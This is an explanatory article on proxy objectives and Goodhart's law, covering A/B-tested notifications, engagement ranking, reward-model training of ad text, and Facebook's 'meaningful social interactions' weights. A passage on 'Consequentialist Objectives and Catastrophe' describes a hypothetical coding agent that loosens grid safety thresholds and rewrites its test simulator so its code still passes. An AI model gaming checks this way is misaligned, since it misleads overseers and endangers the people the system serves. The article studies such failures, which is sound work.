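# Proxy objectives in profit-driven AI systems: how optimising engagement or sales can select for harmful product features, and whether human review prevents it

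## What is a proxy objective, and how does a business come to optimise one?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a company tells a system to maximise in place of what the company actually wants, which is called the target. For example, a company might use clicks as a proxy for interest, or minutes watched as a proxy for enjoyment. Online companies use such numbers to guide much of their software, and now also to train and instruct AI systems. The practice goes wrong when an option scores well on the proxy but is bad for the product's users.

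Suppose a team's only goal this quarter is to raise the number of people who open a language-learning app each week. The team writes forty versions of the app's phone notification, tests each on a random group of users for two weeks, and keeps the one that brings the most people back. The app now sends the winner, "Your friends are ahead of you", to every user, even though it is false for those who have no friends on the app.

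Weekly opens are the proxy objective here. The target is something like customers who learn Spanish and keep paying for the lessons. Opens are one kind of engagement, which means observed use of a product and also includes clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. The comparison between random groups is an A/B test, named after the simplest case, which has two versions, A and B. The testing programme as a whole is the optimiser, meaning whatever searches for options that score well on the proxy objective. The winning message is a harmful option because it scores well and misleads some of the people who receive it. Nobody on the team set out to mislead anyone. Somebody drafted a line that sounded motivating, and the test selected it from forty messages based on return visits.

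### Why not measure the real thing?

Businesses optimise proxies mostly because the results they care about take too long to measure. A company won't know until next year whether a user still pays for lessons then. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that platforms care most about long-term business results, and that ordinary tests cannot run long enough to observe them. The dominant practice is to run a short test and extrapolate. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) points out that a company's main long-run metric, known in the industry as its north star, is also often noisy, so a real improvement can disappear among chance variations. Clicks avoid both problems because they arrive within hours and in great numbers, and the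 company's servers log them anyway. A single number also puts forty designs on the same scale, which makes a decision easy to reach and explain. The workshop's participants were wary of elaborate composite measures, even those that predicted well, because colleagues stop trusting a score when nobody can tell them why it moved.

Short-run proxies also usually work. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, where the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of cases. They also cite a 2012 report from Microsoft, whose researchers could not find one experiment where a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Most participants thought such reversals get more public attention than they deserve, because they make better stories.

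*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term metric. The metrics that respond fastest to a product change therefore tend to be poorer guides to what the company wants.

### Four ways to push a number up

The most familiar optimiser is a ranking model. Each time somebody opens a video or shopping app, the model predicts how likely that person is to click on or watch each item it could show, and puts the likeliest at the top. Most recommendation systems work this way, according to *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), which calls engagement signals "often only a crude proxy for user utility". A click is weak evidence of how much the user valued what came after it.

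Notifications can be optimised in the same way, without a team or a list of forty designs. *TIM* (2024) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that decides when to send them. The system divides the day into slots and predicts, for each slot k, the probability p_k that the user will click on a notification. It then chooses how many notifications to send in each slot, n_k, to maximise the day's expected clicks (p_1n_1 + p_2n_2 + …) within a daily quota. The engineers added a penalty on the squares of the n_k to spread notifications out, so that users would not get one on top of another. But the quantity to be maximised, which the paper presents as the business goal, is the daily click count.

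Repeated A/B testing instead selects among changes that employees think of, such as a reworded cancellation page or a brighter button, and keeps the ones that raised the metric. A single test determines very little about the product, but by Sigerson and colleagues' count, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year, and each winning change becomes part of the product that the next test starts from. After a few years, the app is a combination of winning changes that no one person chose. The process is less mechanical than a ranking model, though. Participants in the workshop described test results as one input among several, alongside judgements about costs and benefits that the metrics do not capture.

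With language models, the search happens during training. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their ad text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained a model called AdLlama for it. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same picture and audience, so the engineers paired those texts and marked the one with more clicks per view as better. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores ad text on how well it should attract clicks. AdLlama then wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure adjusted AdLlama towards the higher-scoring ones. This procedure searches over ways of writing, and the habits it selects carry over into every later ad.

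Training penalised the model for length, because it tended to write ads that were too long, and for straying far from an earlier model that had learned to imitate curated ads. No term in the formula directly scores whether an ad is accurate. In a ten-week A/B test on 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who had the imitation model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true goal is purchases, and that they used clicks because purchases are too sparse to give a steady signal. Advertisers could still edit or ignore the tool's suggestions, but this safeguard works only for problems they notice.

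An AI agent, meaning a language model that can act, for instance by setting prices or sending emails, needs even less preparation. A company can instruct it in words to raise this quarter's profit. The agent generates possible plans, estimates what each would earn, and selects and carries out the one that looks best, quite possibly one that nobody at the company has considered. If the instruction mentions profit but not honesty towards suppliers, whether the agent is honest depends on its training. As with the notifications, the person who wrote the instruction need not have wanted anybody cheated.

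### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

The worry about managing by numbers is older than this software. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England found a seemingly stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used it to argue for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Charles Goodhart, one of those economists, thought the new rules themselves explained much of the breakdown, because they had encouraged banks to compete for deposits in new ways. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he summed up the experience with the half-joking remark that a pattern economists have found in past figures "will tend to collapse" once a government uses it to control the economy.

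That is the original form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the intended goal once it becomes the thing to maximise. The most quoted version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number people have to hit, so it corresponds to the proxy objective and not to the intended goal. One of her examples was exams, where the more a good result becomes an expectation, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

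The management scholar Steven Kerr made a similar point about employers in 1975, the same year as Goodhart. The 1995 update of his paper, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), starts from the claim that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, or pretend to, often doing almost nothing else. An employer who rewards A while hoping for B should therefore expect to get A.

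Both men were describing people who respond to a rule. A ranking model and the forty notifications do not respond to incentives, but selecting on a number can still produce a similar result. Researchers have since worked out formally when it does.

Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr's charge of "folly" in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme that looks inconsistent can be a sensible way to do it. If they are right, a mismatch between what a company rewards and what it says it hopes for is not by itself evidence of a mistake, because the mismatch may be deliberate.

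### A metric that misleads the company, and a feature that pays

A proxy objective can therefore be wrong in two ways. It can have a measurement gap, a difference between the metric and what the company itself wants in the long run. It can also have an incentive gap, a difference between what is profitable for the company and what is good for users or the public.

A Facebook experiment described by Sigerson and colleagues shows the measurement gap. The company removed some of the quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. The removals that mattered most were of the rules against clickbait and against pages that exist to carry advertising. After one month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Anyone who saw only the one-month result would have wrongly concluded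 that clickbait was good for Facebook's business. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it limited notifications to relevant ones. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

These cases also qualify the reassuring figures from Netflix. That analysis compared results at two weeks and two months, but Facebook's clickbait result reversed at some point between one month and two years, so a two-month test might have missed it. Few platforms have run many long experiments, so nobody can be very sure how rare slow reversals are. The workshop's participants did agree on where they tend to occur, including in changes to signals of content quality.

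Pinterest, by contrast, got a lasting gain from badging, the small marker on an app's icon that shows something is waiting. Badges raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after the test began, and the effect shrank to a steady 2.5% over a test of more than a year. Nothing went wrong from the company's side, since the early result exaggerated the gain but got its direction right. But a count of daily users can't show whether the badges were good for users, because it counts someone who was glad of the reminder the same as someone who checks the app out of a habit they dislike. If most of the gain came from the second group, the badge would be a harmful feature that kept benefiting the company, and the gap between the company's interests and its users' would be one of incentives.

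The two gaps call for different remedies. A better metric closes the first: if Facebook could perfectly forecast its own long-run results, it would remove the clickbait, because the clickbait was hurting the company. With the same forecast, Pinterest would keep the badge, because the badge is worth having for the company. Pinterest could also measure how its users feel about the habit, but it would then only know how the badge harms them. To remove it, the company would have to accept fewer visits, and it would need a reason other than the metric to do so.

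How much a company would have to give up varies a great deal, and it can be very little. Besbes and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of a platform with two slots to fill. Popular items please everyone a little, while niche items please a few people enormously and the rest not at all. When the enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. An alternative policy offers one of each and drops the niche item once a user's choices suggest that it does not suit them. For a platform that cares only about the next visit, this alternative lowers engagement by 10.6%. For a patient one (with a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each visit counts for 1% less than the one before), it lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the value to users by 53.4%. These results come from a model in which the only harm to users is missing items they would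 have enjoyed. Adopting a better long-run metric amounts to being more patient, which in the model shrinks the reduction in engagement but never turns it into a gain, so a system told to maximise only engagement would still never show the niche item.

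## Why does optimising a proxy favour harmful options?

The winner among the forty notifications was misleading, which could have been bad luck. If two of the forty drafts were misleading, a random pick would be misleading 5% of the time. Theoretical work on proxy objectives gives two reasons to expect optimisation to select harmful options more often than random choice would. Harmful options can be over-represented among the highest scorers, and optimising what a company measures can use up things the company does not measure.

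### A score that leaves out the penalty

*An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) makes the statistical argument using the example of an insurer that lets an AI system choose its prices. Each option is a pricing rule that turns a customer's details into a quote. The system searches a vast number of these rules, and some of them discriminate. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several motor insurers quoted appreciably more to a fictitious Mohammed Smith than to a John Smith with the same details. A discriminatory rule can look profitable until a court, a regulator or a boycott costs the insurer money.

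For each option, Beale and colleagues write

T = A − C + Q

The system picks the option with the highest apparent return, A, which it calculates in advance. A is the proxy objective, and the target is T, the true return to the company. A does not include C, the cost of any penalty that outsiders later impose, and an option counts as unethical if C is above zero. Q covers every other error in the forecast.

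Rearranging the equation gives A = (T − Q) + C. Suppose that ethical and unethical options are equally good for the insurer once it has paid the penalties, so that T − Q has the same distribution in both groups. Unethical options then have a higher average A, by exactly their average penalty. Their A will usually vary more too, because their penalties differ, while every ethical option has a penalty of zero.

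The argument depends heavily on that supposition, which amounts to assuming that unethical options earn enough extra at the start to cover the penalties they attract later. Some do, but a pricing rule that insulted customers at random would attract penalties without earning anything extra, and its apparent return would be no higher than that of other rules. Whether harmful options earn more at the start depends on the product and can't be derived from the algebra.

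### How a small advantage becomes a large one

Beale and colleagues measure the effect with the unethical odds ratio. Let h be the share of harmful options among all those available, and p the probability that the optimiser chooses a harmful one. The ratio is p/(1 − p) divided by h/(1 − h), which is how many times higher the odds of a harmful choice are with the optimiser than with random selection. At a ratio of 1, the optimiser is as likely as random selection to choose a harmful option. At a ratio of 10, it has a 35% chance of choosing a harmful option if 5% of the options are harmful, and a 9% chance if 1% are.

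How large the ratio gets depends on how common extreme returns are. In a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a fat-tailed one, the chance that an option returns more than x shrinks in proportion to x^−v. The number v is the tail index, and a small v means that enormous returns are fairly common. Now stretch the returns of the harmful options by a factor of 1 + g, so that g is their extra spread. A harmful option beats x whenever its unstretched return would have beaten x/(1 + g), and the chance of that is (1 + g)^v times x^−v. At any high score, then, a harmful option is (1 + g)^v times as likely as an ethical one to do better. A larger search raises the score needed to win, but x has dropped out of the comparison, so the proportion stays the same. As the number of options grows, the unethical odds ratio settles at

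(1 + g)^v

If g = 0.5, v = 7 and 5% of options are harmful, the ratio is 1.5^7, or about 17. The odds of picking a harmful option at random are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying these by 17 gives odds of 0.90, or a 47% probability that the winning option is harmful. With g = 0.05, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability is 7%, so the result is very sensitive to the extra spread. A higher average return for harmful options makes no difference in this limit, because a fixed bonus is negligible compared with the enormous return needed to win.

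Normally distributed returns behave differently, because extreme values are much rarer. With g still at 0.5 and returns measured in standard deviations of the ethical options, a harmful option is 17 times as likely as an ethical one to score above 3, about 400 times as likely to score above 4.5, and about 32,000 times as likely to score above 6. A larger search raises the winning score, and at a high enough score almost every option still in contention is harmful, however few there were to begin with. The chance of a harmful winner therefore tends to 1 as the search grows. With normal returns, this happens even if the harmful options have no extra spread, as long as their average return is slightly higher.

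A search of realistic size can be far from the limit. Beale and colleagues simulated searches over 10,000 options, a tenth of them harmful, and counted how often the search chose a harmful one. They compared normally distributed returns with returns from two Student t distributions, which have fatter tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom.

| Advantage of the harmful options | Normal returns | Student t, 12 degrees of freedom | Student t, 4 degrees of freedom |
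|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Spread 20% larger | 54.0% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% | 20.7% |

### Where the principle stops working

In the top row, harmful options make up 10% of the total and have no advantage, so they win about 10% of the time. Selection only amplifies an existing advantage. It can also favour ethical options: if their returns have the fatter tail, the best of them will win almost every time in a large enough search. A language app might well find that a very good new lesson brings back more people than any trick in a notification.

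The calculations also treat every option as an independent draw, whereas real options are often variants of one another. "Your friends are ahead of you" and "Your friends are getting ahead" would score much the same, so forty drafts may amount to only a handful of separate attempts. With normally distributed returns, the probability approaches 1 as the number of separate attempts grows, so counting near-duplicates as separate overstates it. Beale and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number of attempts from how far apart two options have to be before their extreme returns become unrelated. In an artificial example, where returns changed gradually between 1,001 independent values, a distance of two steps was enough. When the harmful options are close together, there is no general formula, and the result depends on where they lie and how returns vary around them.

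Beale and colleagues doubt that a company could make harmful options rare enough to keep an optimiser from favouring them, since somebody could presumably tweak almost any ethical strategy into a more profitable unethical one.

The model's most serious restriction is that it defines an option as unethical only if somebody may later penalise the company for it. This covers some large cases, such as payment protection insurance, which cost banks $62 billion in penalties and compensation. But a harm that nobody penalises has C = 0, so the model counts it as ethical. If Pinterest's badges gave people a habit they disliked, and no fine, lawsuit or boycott followed, the model would count the badges as ethical. The principle as Beale and colleagues derive it is therefore about a company failing to measure penalties that it may later pay itself.

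Part of the argument still applies to harms that go unpunished. The steps from the odds ratio onwards require only that harmful options have higher or more variable scores, for whatever reason. A misleading notification, for example, may score higher because people believe it. In that case the penalty no longer explains the advantage, so someone has to show with data that the advantage exists.

### Taking from what the metric omits

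An optimiser can also do damage when there is no separate class of harmful options. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who values several attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy objective that covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond a certain point the machine can increase one only by reducing another.

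One of their examples is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is represented by a number, and total value is the sum of the four. To reflect the limits on users' attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of these numbers at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is feasible to measure, so the designer puts those two in the proxy and leaves out diversity and well-being.

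Suppose the feed starts at 1 for each of the measured attributes and 7 for each of the others. The squares add up to 100, and the total value is 16. The machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, which helps at first because the feed had too little of both. Total value peaks at 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. But the proxy is then only 10 out of a possible 14.1, so the machine keeps going. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops with the two measured attributes at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. Total value is now 14.1, less than the starting 16, even though the proxy rose at every step.

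Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by reducing a missing attribute further in exchange for more of a measured one. They add that this outcome is not necessarily bad, since the gains in measured attributes might outweigh the losses.

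Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. Name any level of utility, however low. Continued optimisation will push utility below that level if two things are true:

- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, whatever level of utility is chosen.
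- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The theorem applies to any method of optimising a fixed proxy that leaves something out, as long as the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes. The theorem's compactness condition is also necessary. If it fails, a machine can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without permanently lowering utility.

Diminishing returns are the usual way to satisfy the compactness condition. The condition holds if each extra unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses, eventually almost none, provided that value and resource use both add up across attributes and that every unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources. In the feed, the tenth unit of revenue uses far more attention than the first and is worth no more. Past some point, trading attention for revenue causes a net loss that the proxy doesn't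 include.

How relevant the theorem is to a company depends on two features of its product. First, "arbitrarily low" requires something that can get arbitrarily bad. The diversity of a feed can't go below zero, which is why the example stopped at 14.1, but well-being can fall much further. Second, the model assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, and often they don't. If varied content keeps people coming back, maximising return visits favours variety, even if nobody programmed the system to provide it. The theorem is therefore a concern mainly for attributes that bring in no clicks or revenue of their own.

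Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also measure value to the designer, or "principal", so their result applies to users only insofar as the designer cares about them. The same mathematics applies if the users' utility replaces the company's, but the gap between the proxy and that utility is then a matter of incentives. They show that updating the proxy as the world changes can prevent the decline, but this assumes that the people updating it want to prevent it.

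Economists had described a similar problem among employees thirty years earlier. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. Teachers are the classic example, because a school can measure test scores much more easily than curiosity. If the tasks compete for the same effort and the school pays a bonus for test scores, teachers give up some of that bonus when they spend time on anything else, so they spend less time on the unmeasured task. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with a small bonus or a flat salary.

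The flat salary works because people, such as teachers, will usually do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work when no incentive draws them away from it. A ranking model has no professional habits and does nothing useful without an objective, so a company cannot copy the remedy directly. It can only decide how hard to optimise and what else to include in the objective.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

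These mechanisms are distinct, although people often call both Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy is the target plus some error, so choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. The tallest candidates will be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. The paper treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because statistical methods can correct for an error of known size. Beale and colleagues' principle is similar, with the unforeseen penalty as the error.

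In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. One reminder a day may help somebody learn Spanish, but twenty will not. This variant is harder to anticipate because the past data come from the range where the proxy still tracked the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed is an example, since its value rose with the proxy up to 20 and then fell.

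In causal Goodhart, a proxy is correlated with the goal, but increasing the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with the length of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody exploits the proxy on purpose, as when a publisher writes headlines to suit a ranking model.

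One product can suffer from several of these at once, and the remedies differ. More data will help with a regressional error but will not stop the publisher, who can study the new ranking model as easily as the old one.

### Do fat tails help or hurt?

In Beale and colleagues' simulations, harmful options were less likely to win when returns had fat tails. A harmful option with both advantages won 20.7% of the time with the fattest tails, compared with 86.8% when returns were normally distributed. Other work on Goodhart's law seems to reach the opposite conclusion.

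Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study language models that learn from a reward model, as AdLlama did. They treat the reward as the true value plus an error. In the simplest version of their argument, the optimiser keeps only options that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. If the error has a fat tail, and the true value is independent of it and has a much thinner tail, the remaining options end up no better on average than options chosen at random, because extremely high scores almost always come from large errors. If the error has a thin tail instead, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options grows indefinitely.

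El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find the same pattern in the correlation between a metric and its target among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With a fat-tailed error and a target that has a maximum, stricter selection first raises the average value of the target, then sharply lowers it, and finally returns it to its level without selection. They offer a rough guide to how strict selection can safely be when errors are fat-tailed. A metric with a 0.9 correlation to the target is safe for choosing about the top half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 is safe for choosing the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% requires 0.99995. An A/B test that keeps one notification out of forty is choosing the top 2.5%, which by this guide requires a correlation above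 0.99, and few business metrics correlate that strongly with anything.

Beale and colleagues study whether the winning option is ethical or unethical. In their main results, returns in both groups have equally fat tails, so an ethical option can have a return large enough to overcome a modest advantage held by the unethical options. Kwa and colleagues study how much of the winning option's score is real. They assume that only the error has a fat tail, so an extremely high score is nearly always the result of error.

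The results agree where their assumptions overlap. Beale and colleagues note that if one group has a fatter tail than the other, that group supplies the top-scoring option in the limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the target has the fatter tail, the metric becomes an almost perfect guide to it among the very highest scorers. In each case the outcome depends on what produces the most extreme scores. For notifications, it depends on whether the best-performing message is more likely to be unusually useful or unusually manipulative.

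When tails are thin, stronger optimisation can serve the target and still favour unethical strategies. If returns are again normal with g = 0.5, and the penalties are roughly normal and unrelated to the rest of the return, each extra point of apparent return adds about 0.44 points of true return. As the company searches through more strategies, it makes more money after penalties, but the winning strategy is also more certain to be unethical. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result about thin tails applies to whatever the target is, so when the target is long-run profit, profit can keep growing while customers are worse off.

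### When the error depends on the target

The reassuring results assume that the metric's error is independent of the target, but Kwa and colleagues accept that the two seem to be related in practice. In their simple example, the metric is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes large errors, in either direction, about ordinary ones. Even though all the tails are thin and the errors average zero, selecting hard on the metric produces ordinary options, because only ordinary options can be badly overrated.

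They think something similar happens in real systems. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by a language model with one of the two. The distributions looked mostly thin-tailed, although one result was ambiguous. Thin-tailed errors should be harmless if they are independent of true quality, but earlier experiments had found that training hard against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. They suggest this happens because the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones.

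Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what such dependence does when both the target and the error are normal. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error, and k the covariance between them, which is negative if the error tends to be large when the target is low. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average value of the target is about

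m × (a + k) / (a + b + 2k)

If the target varies more than the error, this fraction is always positive, and the target rises along with the metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign, because the target keeps improving even though its correlation with the metric among the top scorers fades to zero. Their proof requires the target to vary more than the error, and the formula shows why. If a = 1, b = 4 and k = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so the target falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point on the metric. This can happen without a fat tail if the error is large and tends to rise as the target falls, as it would if the emptiest articles had the most enticing headlines.

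When the metric's error is fat-tailed and depends on the target, there is no limit to the damage that optimising the metric can do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every value of the target, so an auditor who checked only those two figures would find nothing wrong. However, the tail of the error is slightly fatter where the target is worse, and selecting hard enough on the metric drives the average value of the target towards minus infinity. They designed this case to be extreme, but milder dependence can also matter. In their small simulation of a feed that shapes its user's tastes, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the target, yet the algorithm that did best on the metric scored 986 on the target, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539.

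### Objectives for very capable systems

A team testing notifications can do only limited harm, because the worst draft on its list is merely misleading. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a far more capable system with a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. In one of their examples, an electricity company has a coding agent maintain its grid software and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the grid exposed to a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent would have been safer, since one that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted.

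Their theorem concerns how much the designer would have to tell such a system to keep it safe. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The lower baseline is what the designer could expect from a very capable system that pursues an unrelated objective. The higher one is what the designer could expect from a system that knows nothing and so achieves nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. For performance to stay above the threshold, the proxy objective must contain at least D/q bits of information about what the designer really wants, where D is the distance from the lower baseline to the threshold and q is the probability that a capable system could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. When almost every outcome is worthless and any particular one is hard to achieve, this requirement can become impossible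 to meet.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The designer must fix the objective in advance, and what the designer values must be unrelated to what is achievable. The value of each outcome must also be independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this last condition as a limitation and extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes, where a system that learns about one outcome learns about the whole cluster. They argue that the requirement stays enormous, but this argument also assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are either all achievable or all out of reach.

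The size of the requirement also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where a perfect outcome is worth 1, pursuing an unrelated objective yields about 0.01, and q is one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. That is a lot to write by hand but not much for a training dataset. Marklund and colleagues envisage far larger quantities, around millions of terabytes. For the requirement to reach that size with the same q, the result of pursuing the wrong objective would have to be almost exactly worthless, with almost no variation. They also prove that a system under the right limits can do better than one with no information, even when its objective contains very little information.

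## What does ranking for engagement do to recommendation feeds?

Recommendation feeds are a good place to test these arguments because researchers can see what ranking changes by comparing them with chronological feeds, which show posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Social media platforms used to work this way, and some still offer a chronological feed as an option.

The ranking model behind a social media feed predicts several kinds of engagement for each post, such as likes, replies and shares. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, and one of them was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The platform then combines the predictions into a single score,

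score = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + w_3p_3 + …

where each p is the probability of one kind of engagement and each w is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The probabilities come from data, but employees choose the weights, which fix how many likes a reply is worth.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 engagement on Facebook was falling, and in December the company decided to rank its News Feed by a new metric. CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal documents, reports that the company called it "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and launched it early in 2018. Facebook wanted to encourage personal connection, especially between friends and family, and used a points total as a proxy for it. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a message earned 30, according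 to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on how the two people were connected.

This example scores two hypothetical posts for the same user, without the multipliers. For a holiday photo, the model predicts a 30% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reaction and a 0.5% chance of a significant comment, so the photo scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.65. For a combative political post, the chances are 5%, 6% and 4%, which gives 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.55. The political post ranks higher, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo, because a significant comment earns 30 points whether it is furious or warm.

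Facebook had built the first version of MSI in just over a month. In an internal note quoted by CNN, an employee asked how the team could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in that time. A company spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since the feed had already considered likes, comments and shares. She added that significant research had gone into it and that Facebook had tested various versions before launch.

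In 2017, Facebook gave each emoji reaction the weight of five likes, and some employees expected this to cause problems. One warned that it could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In November 2019, an internal study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on misinformation and low-quality civic news than on other civic and health posts.

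Publishers noticed the change too. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reporting for the Wall Street Journal, describe an email that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, sent to a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti complained that this gave publishers a reason to produce more divisive material. Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the new ranking had forced them to "skew negative", according to a 2019 internal report described in Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

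Facebook later cut the weights on reactions. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, and the weight on "angry" was eventually cut to zero. But the Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, resisted some other proposed fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement.

The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* made the story famous, but its headline is misleading. As Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected, the extra weight applied to all five new emojis, including "love". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The weight on reactions therefore probably lifted many more affectionate posts than angry ones. The 30 points for comments look like a better explanation for what Peretti saw,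 though the effect of one weight can't be separated from the rest of the formula using his email. The documents are good evidence of what employees and publishers thought was happening, but researchers need an experiment to measure how much ranking itself changes a feed.

### Why people keep watching things they don't value

Someone who writes an angry comment might prefer a feed with fewer arguments. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. A considerate host might refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

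In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to continue. After each item, the reflective side is still interested with probability q. While it is, each item is worth v on average, and the user gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing, but the user still gives up W for each one.

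An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) items that the user wanted, followed by p/(1 − p) items watched on impulse. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility of a visit would be negative, the reflective side keeps the user away altogether.

When W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, a user whose feed has p = 0.2 watches 5.25 items and gets a utility of 4.75. In an otherwise identical but more compelling feed, with p = 0.8, the user watches 9 items and gets a utility of 1. An A/B test on session length would choose the more compelling feed, even though it lowers the user's utility by almost four-fifths.

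If the team keeps raising p, session length peaks at 10 items when p reaches 5/6, where the user's utility is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the team would see months of steady gains and then a sudden departure. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform varies only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

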